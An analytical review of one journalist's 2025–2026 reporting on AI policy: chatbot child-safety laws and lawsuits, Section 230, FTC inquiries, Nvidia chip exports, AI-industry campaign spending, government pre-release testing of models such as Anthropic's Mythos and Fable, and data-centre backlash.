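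Just before the hearing, OpenAI said it was developing a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and technology to estimate which users were under 18. Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley demanded internal documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

No article on the hearing has a confirmed Feiner byline. Seven months later, she linked to the hearing in *AI backlash is coming for elections* (April 2026) as one sign that both parties worry about companion chatbots, programs that behave like a friend or partner. Since then, she has published mostly short posts on the subject.

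In the headline of a June 2026 post, Feiner reported that New York state lawmakers had voted to "bar AI chatbots from acting like companions to kids". In the text below it, she described a restriction on letting teenagers use chatbots that suggest they are human. These restrictions differ, because a chatbot could admit to being software in every message and still act as a teenager's closest friend. A company would want to know which restriction the bill imposes. Feiner made clear that the bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, and she connected it to the lawsuits against AI companies, some of which had already been settled.

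NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found technology companies trying to shape state safety rules, including their definitions, so that the rules exempt some of the companies' key products. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose argued that many of the bills copy ideas that have not worked for social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. She preferred parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

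Bereaved families kept pressing Congress for strict rules. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported on a letter they sent in April to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees, shortly before a committee session on legislation. The main objection to such bills is that a rule meant to protect some people restricts everyone, which is similar to the objection to the Take It Down Act. Writing for the EFF, Mullin (2026) made that argument against one federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. He accepted that Congress should examine how children use AI, but thought families should be free to reach different answers.

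In May 2026, Feiner (2026) reported in a short post that OpenAI had endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make online platforms protect minors from harm. OpenAI joined Snap and Microsoft in supporting it, while the major technology trade groups remained opposed. Feiner noted that a House committee had passed a heavily rewritten version and that a Senate committee was preparing its own. The endorsement is therefore hard to interpret, because the bill's effect on OpenAI depends on which version becomes law. Senators first introduced the bill in February 2022 with social media in mind, nine months before ChatGPT was released, so a chatbot company may have had little to lose by supporting it. In the deepfakes article, published within days of this post, Feiner let Franks ask at length why companies welcome regulation, and the post would have benefited from a sentence on the same question.

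In May 2026, Feiner also posted about the Florida State University shooting. A victim's family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's "defective" design had helped and encouraged the accused gunman. Florida's attorney general was already investigating. The shooting happened in April 2025, though Feiner's phrase "April's mass shooting" would have suggested April 2026 to readers.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the shooting a tragedy and said ChatGPT was "not responsible for this terrible crime". He said it had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. His claim that it encouraged nothing illegal answers the family directly, and a court can check it against the chat logs. His point about public sources is a weaker reply to a claim about design, because a chatbot, unlike a library book, might be able to detect that a user's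 questions are becoming alarming. Product liability cases are meant to decide questions like whether OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to do so. Feiner quoted Pusateri at length but did not quote the family, so her readers got far more detail about the defence than about the accusation.

### Section 230 and the FTC

Section 230 can affect whether suits like this reach a jury. Feiner's recent reporting on that law has mostly concerned social media. *Meta's historic loss in court could cost a lot more than $375 million* (May 2026) followed New Mexico's child-safety case after a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, wanted a judge to impose changes on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, including age checks, an end to encrypted messages for minors, and the detection of 99 per cent of new child sexual abuse material.

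Meta objected that nobody could verify the last of these. To show that it had caught 99 per cent, it would need to know the total, which would mean finding all of it. Feiner took the objection seriously and also gave the state's answer, that the court and an independent monitor would have some discretion. She disclosed that one of Meta's defenders, the group Stop Child Predators, had received money from a trade group that Meta backs. The article is more balanced than the one on deepfakes, and it benefits from an interview with Torrez, who had come to Washington to lobby for an overhaul of Section 230. He told her that without the law's protection, companies would more often have to "make their case to a jury".

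It is doubtful that Section 230 protects chatbot makers at all. It bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, that user is the other provider, but if ChatGPT writes the false sentence, there may be no other provider, because the company's own system composed it. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) sets out this reading but describes the question as still "hotly debated". A company could reply that its model only responds to a user's prompt and recombines what other people wrote, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites. That reply is strongest when a chatbot quotes a source, and weakest when it invents something or plays a character in a long private conversation with a teenager.

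The question arose while Feiner was still at CNBC, though no CNBC article on it has a confirmed Feiner byline. In June 2023, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed settling it with a bill that would have excluded claims based on generative AI from Section 230 (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, 2023). Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote the original law, called AI "uncharted territory" that September. Hawley told the Senate that the bill would let parents go to court on the "same terms as anybody else" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*). He was trying to pass it without a recorded vote, which any one senator can block, and Cruz blocked it.

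Two years later, an expert told Fortune (2025) that the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content, but acknowledged that no court had settled the matter. OpenAI's reply in the Florida case is consistent with that view, since in the statement Feiner printed, Pusateri disputed what ChatGPT had done but did not claim immunity. His point about public sources would arguably matter more in a Section 230 argument than in the one he made, because it presents ChatGPT as passing on what others have published.

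The FTC can act without waiting for Congress or for a ruling on Section 230, because its power over unfair and deceptive practices already covers AI companies. In July 2023 it began investigating OpenAI, asking among other things about false statements that ChatGPT had made about real people. In September 2025, days before the Senate hearing, it ordered seven companies to explain how they build, test and earn money from their chatbots and what protections they have. The companies included Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI, Snap and xAI (Tech Policy Press, 2025). The orders were closer to a compulsory study than to the sweeping investigation Tech Policy Press described, because the FTC used a power that lets it collect information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. They could lead to a report or to later cases, but carried no penalty for what the companies disclosed. Feiner's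 April article linked to the announcement in the sentence that mentioned the Senate hearing.

### Copyright and likeness

The Copyright Office published two reports that overlap with these disputes, but no article by Feiner about either has been confirmed. In July 2024 the office recommended a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, realistic AI copies of a person's voice or appearance. In May 2025 it concluded that training AI on copyrighted works is sometimes fair use and sometimes infringement, depending on how developers obtained the works and whether the results compete with them. The day after that second report was published, the Trump administration dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter.

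Senators introduced their version of the NO FAKES Act on the day the first report came out. Unlike the Take It Down Act, it would let people sue over replicas of themselves, sexual or not. It would also require platforms to remove replicas after a complaint. The bill exempts news reporting and parody, but a platform that has to decide quickly whether a video is parody has the same reason to delete it as one that has 48 hours to judge an intimate image.

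## AI companies and the Trump administration: chips, competition, money and model testing, 2025 to 2026

A president can affect AI companies a good deal without new legislation. Federal agencies decide which chips Nvidia may sell abroad, whether to sue Microsoft, and how closely to examine a new model before its release. Feiner covered these decisions unevenly in 2025 and 2026. For example, she broke news about Microsoft but left most of the chip coverage to colleagues.

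### Nvidia's sales to China

Export controls are government limits on selling certain technology to other countries. The US government has tightened them for years because it fears that China could use American technology for military purposes. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, wants the revenue from sales abroad. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to balance the two concerns with a new framework for chip exports, according to Fortune (2025). The Trump administration then changed the policy several times within a year.

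In April 2025 the White House restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, chips the companies had tailored to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia expected about $5.5 billion in charges as a result (Feng, 2025, *Nvidia discloses that U.S. will limit sales of advanced chips to China*). The administration reversed itself in July. In August Trump said the government would take 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%*), and AMD accepted the same terms. In December he allowed Nvidia to sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to "approved customers" (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*).

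Feiner's one confirmed article on these exports, *Trump wanted to break up Nvidia*, followed the July reversal and attributed it to Trump's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Not long before the reversal, Trump had never heard of Nvidia. He then wanted to break the company up, until Huang won him over and persuaded him to allow the sales. On this account, decisions about both competition and national security depended on how well Huang got on with the president.

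Jennifer Lind, a scholar of international relations at Dartmouth College, drew a harsher conclusion from similar facts. She told Fortune (2025) that the revenue deal suggested "political whim and personalist politics" now decided what companies could sell, when careful calculation about Chinese military power should. Her criticism is persuasive because taking a share of the revenue doesn't reduce the security risk. If the H20 would help China's army, it would help just as much after Nvidia paid the 15%, and if it wouldn't, the government had little reason to block it in April. One can still argue that selling weaker chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, but that would be equally true without the payment.

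Other reporters at The Verge covered the rest. In *Trump says Nvidia can sell more powerful AI chips to China*, Weatherbed reported the December approval and questioned in the subheading whether China would buy the chips. That doubt was reasonable. Late the following February, a Commerce Department official told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Roth's *Senators call on Trump to continue banning Nvidia* described a bipartisan resolution against selling the best chips to China.

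### Campaign money and borrowed money

Huang could make his case to Trump in person, but others in the industry have put money into congressional elections, mostly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Feiner (2026) gave the main amounts in her April article on the AI backlash. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, had raised $140 million, she reported, citing Axios. Its main funders were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the technology investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. On the other side, Public First Action, which works with super PACs that support candidates who favour safeguards, had $50 million in cash, including $20 million from Anthropic.

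The gap is less exact than these figures suggest, because one is a total raised and the other is what remained in the bank. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, so Anthropic's gift is public only because Anthropic announced it. A spokesman for the group has since said that the gift may pay only for educating the public about AI policy, not for political purposes. That makes it less directly comparable to Brockman's money than it first appears.

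Feiner gave the example of Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker who cosponsored the RAISE Act and whose race both groups spent heavily on. She described him as running for re-election, but he was running for Congress, which explains why national groups cared so much.

More than 60 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats told the polling firm Ipsos that the government should regulate AI and that development should slow down. Yet when pollsters ask people what is on their minds, AI doesn't come near the top, "at least not yet", as Alec Tyson of Ipsos put it. Companies may be spending millions on the issue to gain influence with officials, whether or not voters are watching. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told Feiner that the public story differs from "who actually has power". Tyson also said that ordinary Americans often follow the politicians they already support.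 If so, money spent while most candidates have no settled view on AI could buy more influence than money spent later.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps run Public First Action, was more bullish, saying pollsters had "never seen an issue rise up those ranks faster". Carson needs politicians to believe this, so Tyson's more cautious reading deserves more weight. Events since then have not contradicted it. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

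Spending grew, and by late June groups affiliated with Public First had spent $16.6 million on congressional races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). In the same piece, the independent researcher Molly White said the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". But the contest had more than two sides, since Meta was funding its own super PACs in Texas and California, and Google and Meta were both backing another.

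The day after the elections article, Feiner reported a speech in which Elizabeth Warren said AI companies were borrowing heavily from private credit funds, which face less oversight than banks. Warren said the companies would need revenue to grow at "lightning speed" to service the debt. Because local banks, insurers and pension funds are exposed too, she feared that one failure could set off a crisis like the one in 2008. She wanted Congress to separate risky AI lending from ordinary banking and to rule out a bailout. The article should have included a reply from an AI company or an economist, because whether AI is a bubble depends on revenue forecasts that Warren didn't give.

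In June Feiner relayed a report by the news site NOTUS that Sam Altman had talked to the administration about the government taking a stake in OpenAI to share AI's economic benefits with the public. Such a stake would also give the government a reason to keep OpenAI from failing. Warren wanted to end ties of this kind, but Feiner's short post didn't make that connection.

### What the FTC asked Microsoft's rivals

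Feiner's most substantial original reporting on AI companies, published on 1 June 2026, revealed new details of the FTC's demands for information from Microsoft's competitors. The agency had been investigating Microsoft since 2024, under Biden and then under Trump. It had sent civil investigative demands, legal orders much like subpoenas, to at least half a dozen competitors, and Bloomberg outlined these in February 2026. Feiner's details came from an industry source who had reviewed the letters. The Verge granted the source anonymity because the information was not public.

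The Verge also "verified the document", but the article doesn't explain how, which is normal, since an explanation could expose the source. Readers still have to trust the site on this point. The letters went to Microsoft's competitors, so someone who has read one may well want the investigation to succeed. That possible bias matters less than it would in a story about a company's conduct, because the article mainly reports the FTC's questions, and a source can't easily slant those except by choosing which to pass on.

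The letters generally ran to more than 15 pages, with over 15 questions and many sub-parts. According to the source, the purpose stated in them was to find out whether Microsoft had used unfair methods of competition in cloud computing, software and related services. Cloud computing means renting computing power and storage over the internet, and Microsoft's cloud business is called Azure.

The FTC asked some general questions about the recipients' organisation charts, marketing plans and product roadmaps. It also asked more pointed ones about how the companies bundled products, what discounts they gave, how profitable they were, and what it would cost to enter a market where Microsoft already operates. It requested documents about the effect of Microsoft's policies on competition, and about interoperability (how well different companies' products work together). On AI, it asked about competing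 for customers against businesses that combine extra features with an AI product or with software like the Microsoft 365 office package.

Customers have complained for years that Microsoft's 2019 licensing changes made it much more expensive to run Windows software on any cloud except Azure. Google told the FTC in 2023 that Microsoft used its dominance elsewhere to give its cloud products an "unearned advantage". The concern about AI is similar. If a business already pays for Microsoft 365 and gets an AI assistant with it, a rival assistant may struggle to win that customer even if it is better.

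William Kovacic, a law professor at George Washington University and former FTC chair, told Feiner that agencies usually gather this kind of information early in an investigation. He thought the FTC was trying to work out which companies to watch and how much bundling matters. The letters' references to AI could mean that the agency sees it as an important competitive advantage, or as part of an illegal tying arrangement, in which a company makes customers who want one product take another. The US Justice Department accused Microsoft in 1998 of tying its Internet Explorer browser to Windows, and won in court before settling.

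Kovacic avoided predicting a lawsuit, and Feiner wrote that one was not guaranteed. Kovacic said that a company worth $3 trillion will almost inevitably attract complaints, and that the industry generally regards Microsoft as having the best compliance programme. The headline, "Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target", is fair to all this, though "could" is a cautious word for an inquiry already in its second year.

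Microsoft's spokesperson, Alex Haurek, said the company was cooperating fully and believed its practices promote competition. He pointed to Google's cloud business, which had grown 63% in a year, and Amazon's, which is the largest. This shows that Microsoft has not shut its rivals out, but the complaint about licences could still be right, because a competitor can grow quickly in a booming market and still lose customers who would have to pay more to leave Azure. Feiner let Haurek respond on several points but didn't press him on the licences.

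Ten days before the Microsoft article, in which Google is an accuser, Feiner reported on Google's appeal in its own monopoly case. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share some search data with competitors, including companies that make generative AI. Google objected that its conduct could not have harmed those companies because they "did not even exist" in the period the case covered. It added that they were "already succeeding as wildly as any technology in human history".

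Google's first point is stronger if the remedy is meant to compensate victims, since AI companies were not among them. But a court can also order changes to reopen a market that a monopolist closed, and in that case the most likely new competitors matter more than the old ones. People now ask chatbots many of the questions they once typed into Google. The second point helps Google more, because a company that is already thriving may not need Google's data. Feiner reported the objection without a response from the Justice Department or an AI company, though she noted that the government was also appealing and wanted tougher remedies, such as a sale of Chrome.

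### Testing models before release

The AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that survived the repeal of Biden's order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. No article on the renaming has a confirmed Feiner byline. The new name dropped "safety", which fit an administration that was then playing down the dangers of AI, but the testing continued. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to share their models with the institute. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI review their models before release.

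On 2 June Trump signed an order that broadened such reviews. Feiner reported in *Trump signs executive order to review AI models before they're released* that it directed several agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for assessing what frontier models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. Companies that took part could get confidentiality protections. The order also directed the government to prepare its own defences, especially for critical infrastructure. According to the subheading, companies may choose whether to share anything, and the article notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing, though the headline makes the review sound compulsory.

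Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version at the last minute in May, worried that it could "get in the way" of competing with China. According to a New York Times report that Feiner cited, that draft would have had companies share a model 14 to 90 days before release. The final order asks for "up to 30 days", which shortens the maximum and removes the minimum. Removing the minimum may matter more because, as Feiner describes the terms, a company could comply by handing over its model the day before launch, when testers would have time to learn very little.

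Feiner gives two reasons why an administration that had left AI companies alone wanted to see their models. David Sacks, who had led the hands-off approach, was no longer the White House's AI adviser. And in April Anthropic had given a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, a model that it said had found thousands of serious security flaws, with at least one in each of the main operating systems and browsers. Feiner says only that Mythos "may be" a factor, but the order supports her suggestion, since it deals with cyber capabilities and not with AI risks in general. If Sacks's departure had been the main cause, one might expect a wider change.

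She also thought Mythos had given Anthropic and the administration a chance to improve their relations. They had been in a legal battle over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's AI for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. Schiff had suggested in her April article that the company's refusal to yield, which most voters may never have heard about, could still help its position with the government. By June, what Anthropic had to offer seemed to matter more than the dispute.

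The outside sources quoted in the article all welcomed the order. Carson said, "The White House is officially Mythos-pilled." He and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, also wanted Congress to make protections mandatory. Feiner identified Carson only as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. She left out his role in Public First Action and that group's $20 million from Anthropic, both of which she had reported in April. Readers should have had that information, since Anthropic's model is the story's main explanation for the order. Feiner usually discloses such ties, as she did with the Meta-backed funding of one of Meta's defenders in the New Mexico case.

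Feiner's other work on Mythos concerns the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates US cyberdefence and helps the local officials who run elections and utilities. In April she followed up an Axios report that CISA had no access to Mythos, although the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency were reportedly using it. She read this, together with cuts to CISA's staff and budget, as a sign that the administration didn't consider the agency a priority. The cuts are good evidence for that, but the lack of access is weaker evidence because the article doesn't establish whether Anthropic or the administration was responsible for it. In June Feiner posted that CISA had finally gained access, "just a little late", since attention had moved to the administration's block on Fable, the public version of Mythos with extra safeguards.

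Hayden Field (2026) covered that block, reporting that on Friday 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to shut off its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that day it issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to disable both models for everyone. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things.

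Much of Field's account rests on one anonymous person who took part in the negotiations and whose version tends to favour Anthropic. According to this source, the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 before its release and raised no concerns. If that is right, a company could do exactly what the June order asked and still lose its product within days. Feiner's article on the order had concluded that it reflected "some willingness" to oversee AI companies. Ten days later the administration showed far more willingness when it blocked Fable 5, using a power usually associated with goods like Nvidia's chips. The block did not last, and by November Anthropic had a newer version, Fable 5.2, on general release.

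### Data centres

AI models run in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. More than 70% of Americans oppose building one in their area, according to a Gallup poll that Feiner cited in June. The opposition comes from both parties. Her April article quoted figures from Data Center Watch, a group that tracks such disputes, showing that Republicans made up 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects. Local resistance had blocked or delayed $64 billion of development.

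On 5 June Feiner reported that New York's legislature had passed a one-year moratorium on new data centres with a peak demand of at least 20 megawatts. It would be the first statewide ban of its kind. During the pause, the state's environmental agency would study how much electricity, water and land data centres use and what pollution they cause. Developers would also have to hold and pay for a public hearing at least three months before getting approval.

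The threshold is low by the industry's current standards. New York's grid operator was reviewing 24 proposals totalling more than 9,000 megawatts, an average of at least 375 each, so the ban would cover most of the projects companies want to build. Stacey Sikes of the Long Island Association, a business group, objected that a blanket ban would stop even projects that help the economy, and preferred case-by-case review. Such review would work for noise or land use but less well for electricity, because 24 projects that each look manageable may together be too much for the grid.

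Governor Kathy Hochul had until December to sign or veto the bill, and her spokesperson told Feiner only that the governor would review it. Maine's legislature had passed a longer ban earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it because it made no exception for a project already planned.

In Washington, the administration and its allies took the other side. Feiner posted in June that the Justice Department was trying to get a court to dismiss an NAACP lawsuit alleging that gas turbines powering an xAI data centre in Mississippi pollute the air illegally. The department argued that stopping the turbines would endanger national security because the military relies on Grok, xAI's chatbot. Feiner also posted that three Republican lawmakers had asked for briefings on whether foreign adversaries were stirring up opposition to data centres. Some may be trying, but foreign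 propaganda is not a very convincing explanation for opposition shared by 70% of the country.

Companies have mostly answered the backlash with pledges. Google gave Feiner an interview for her 3 June article on its water commitments. The main one is to replenish more water than its data centres consume by 2030. Google also promised to invest in local water systems, look for alternatives such as reclaimed wastewater, and keep publishing its water use. Ben Townsend, its head of infrastructure and sustainability, hoped that towns would use the list to question other developers. Google put $17 million into new water projects in seven states. Its parent, Alphabet, was then raising $80 billion for its AI expansion.

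Google also argued that US data centres use less than 1% of the water Americans put on their lawns, and that cooling with water can cut a data centre's energy use by about 10% compared with air. The national comparison with lawns is less reassuring for a town with a shrinking reservoir, which depends on its own supply. The pledge to replenish water helps that town only if the water goes back into the same watershed.

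Feiner noted that some researchers had called Google's earlier figures misleading because they left out indirect water use, such as the water power stations consume. When she put the criticism to Townsend, he said Google accounted for indirect use "to the best of our ability". She didn't ask an independent expert about the new commitments. Even if Google keeps all of them, many of its opponents will still object, since only 18% of people in the Gallup poll gave excessive water use as a reason.
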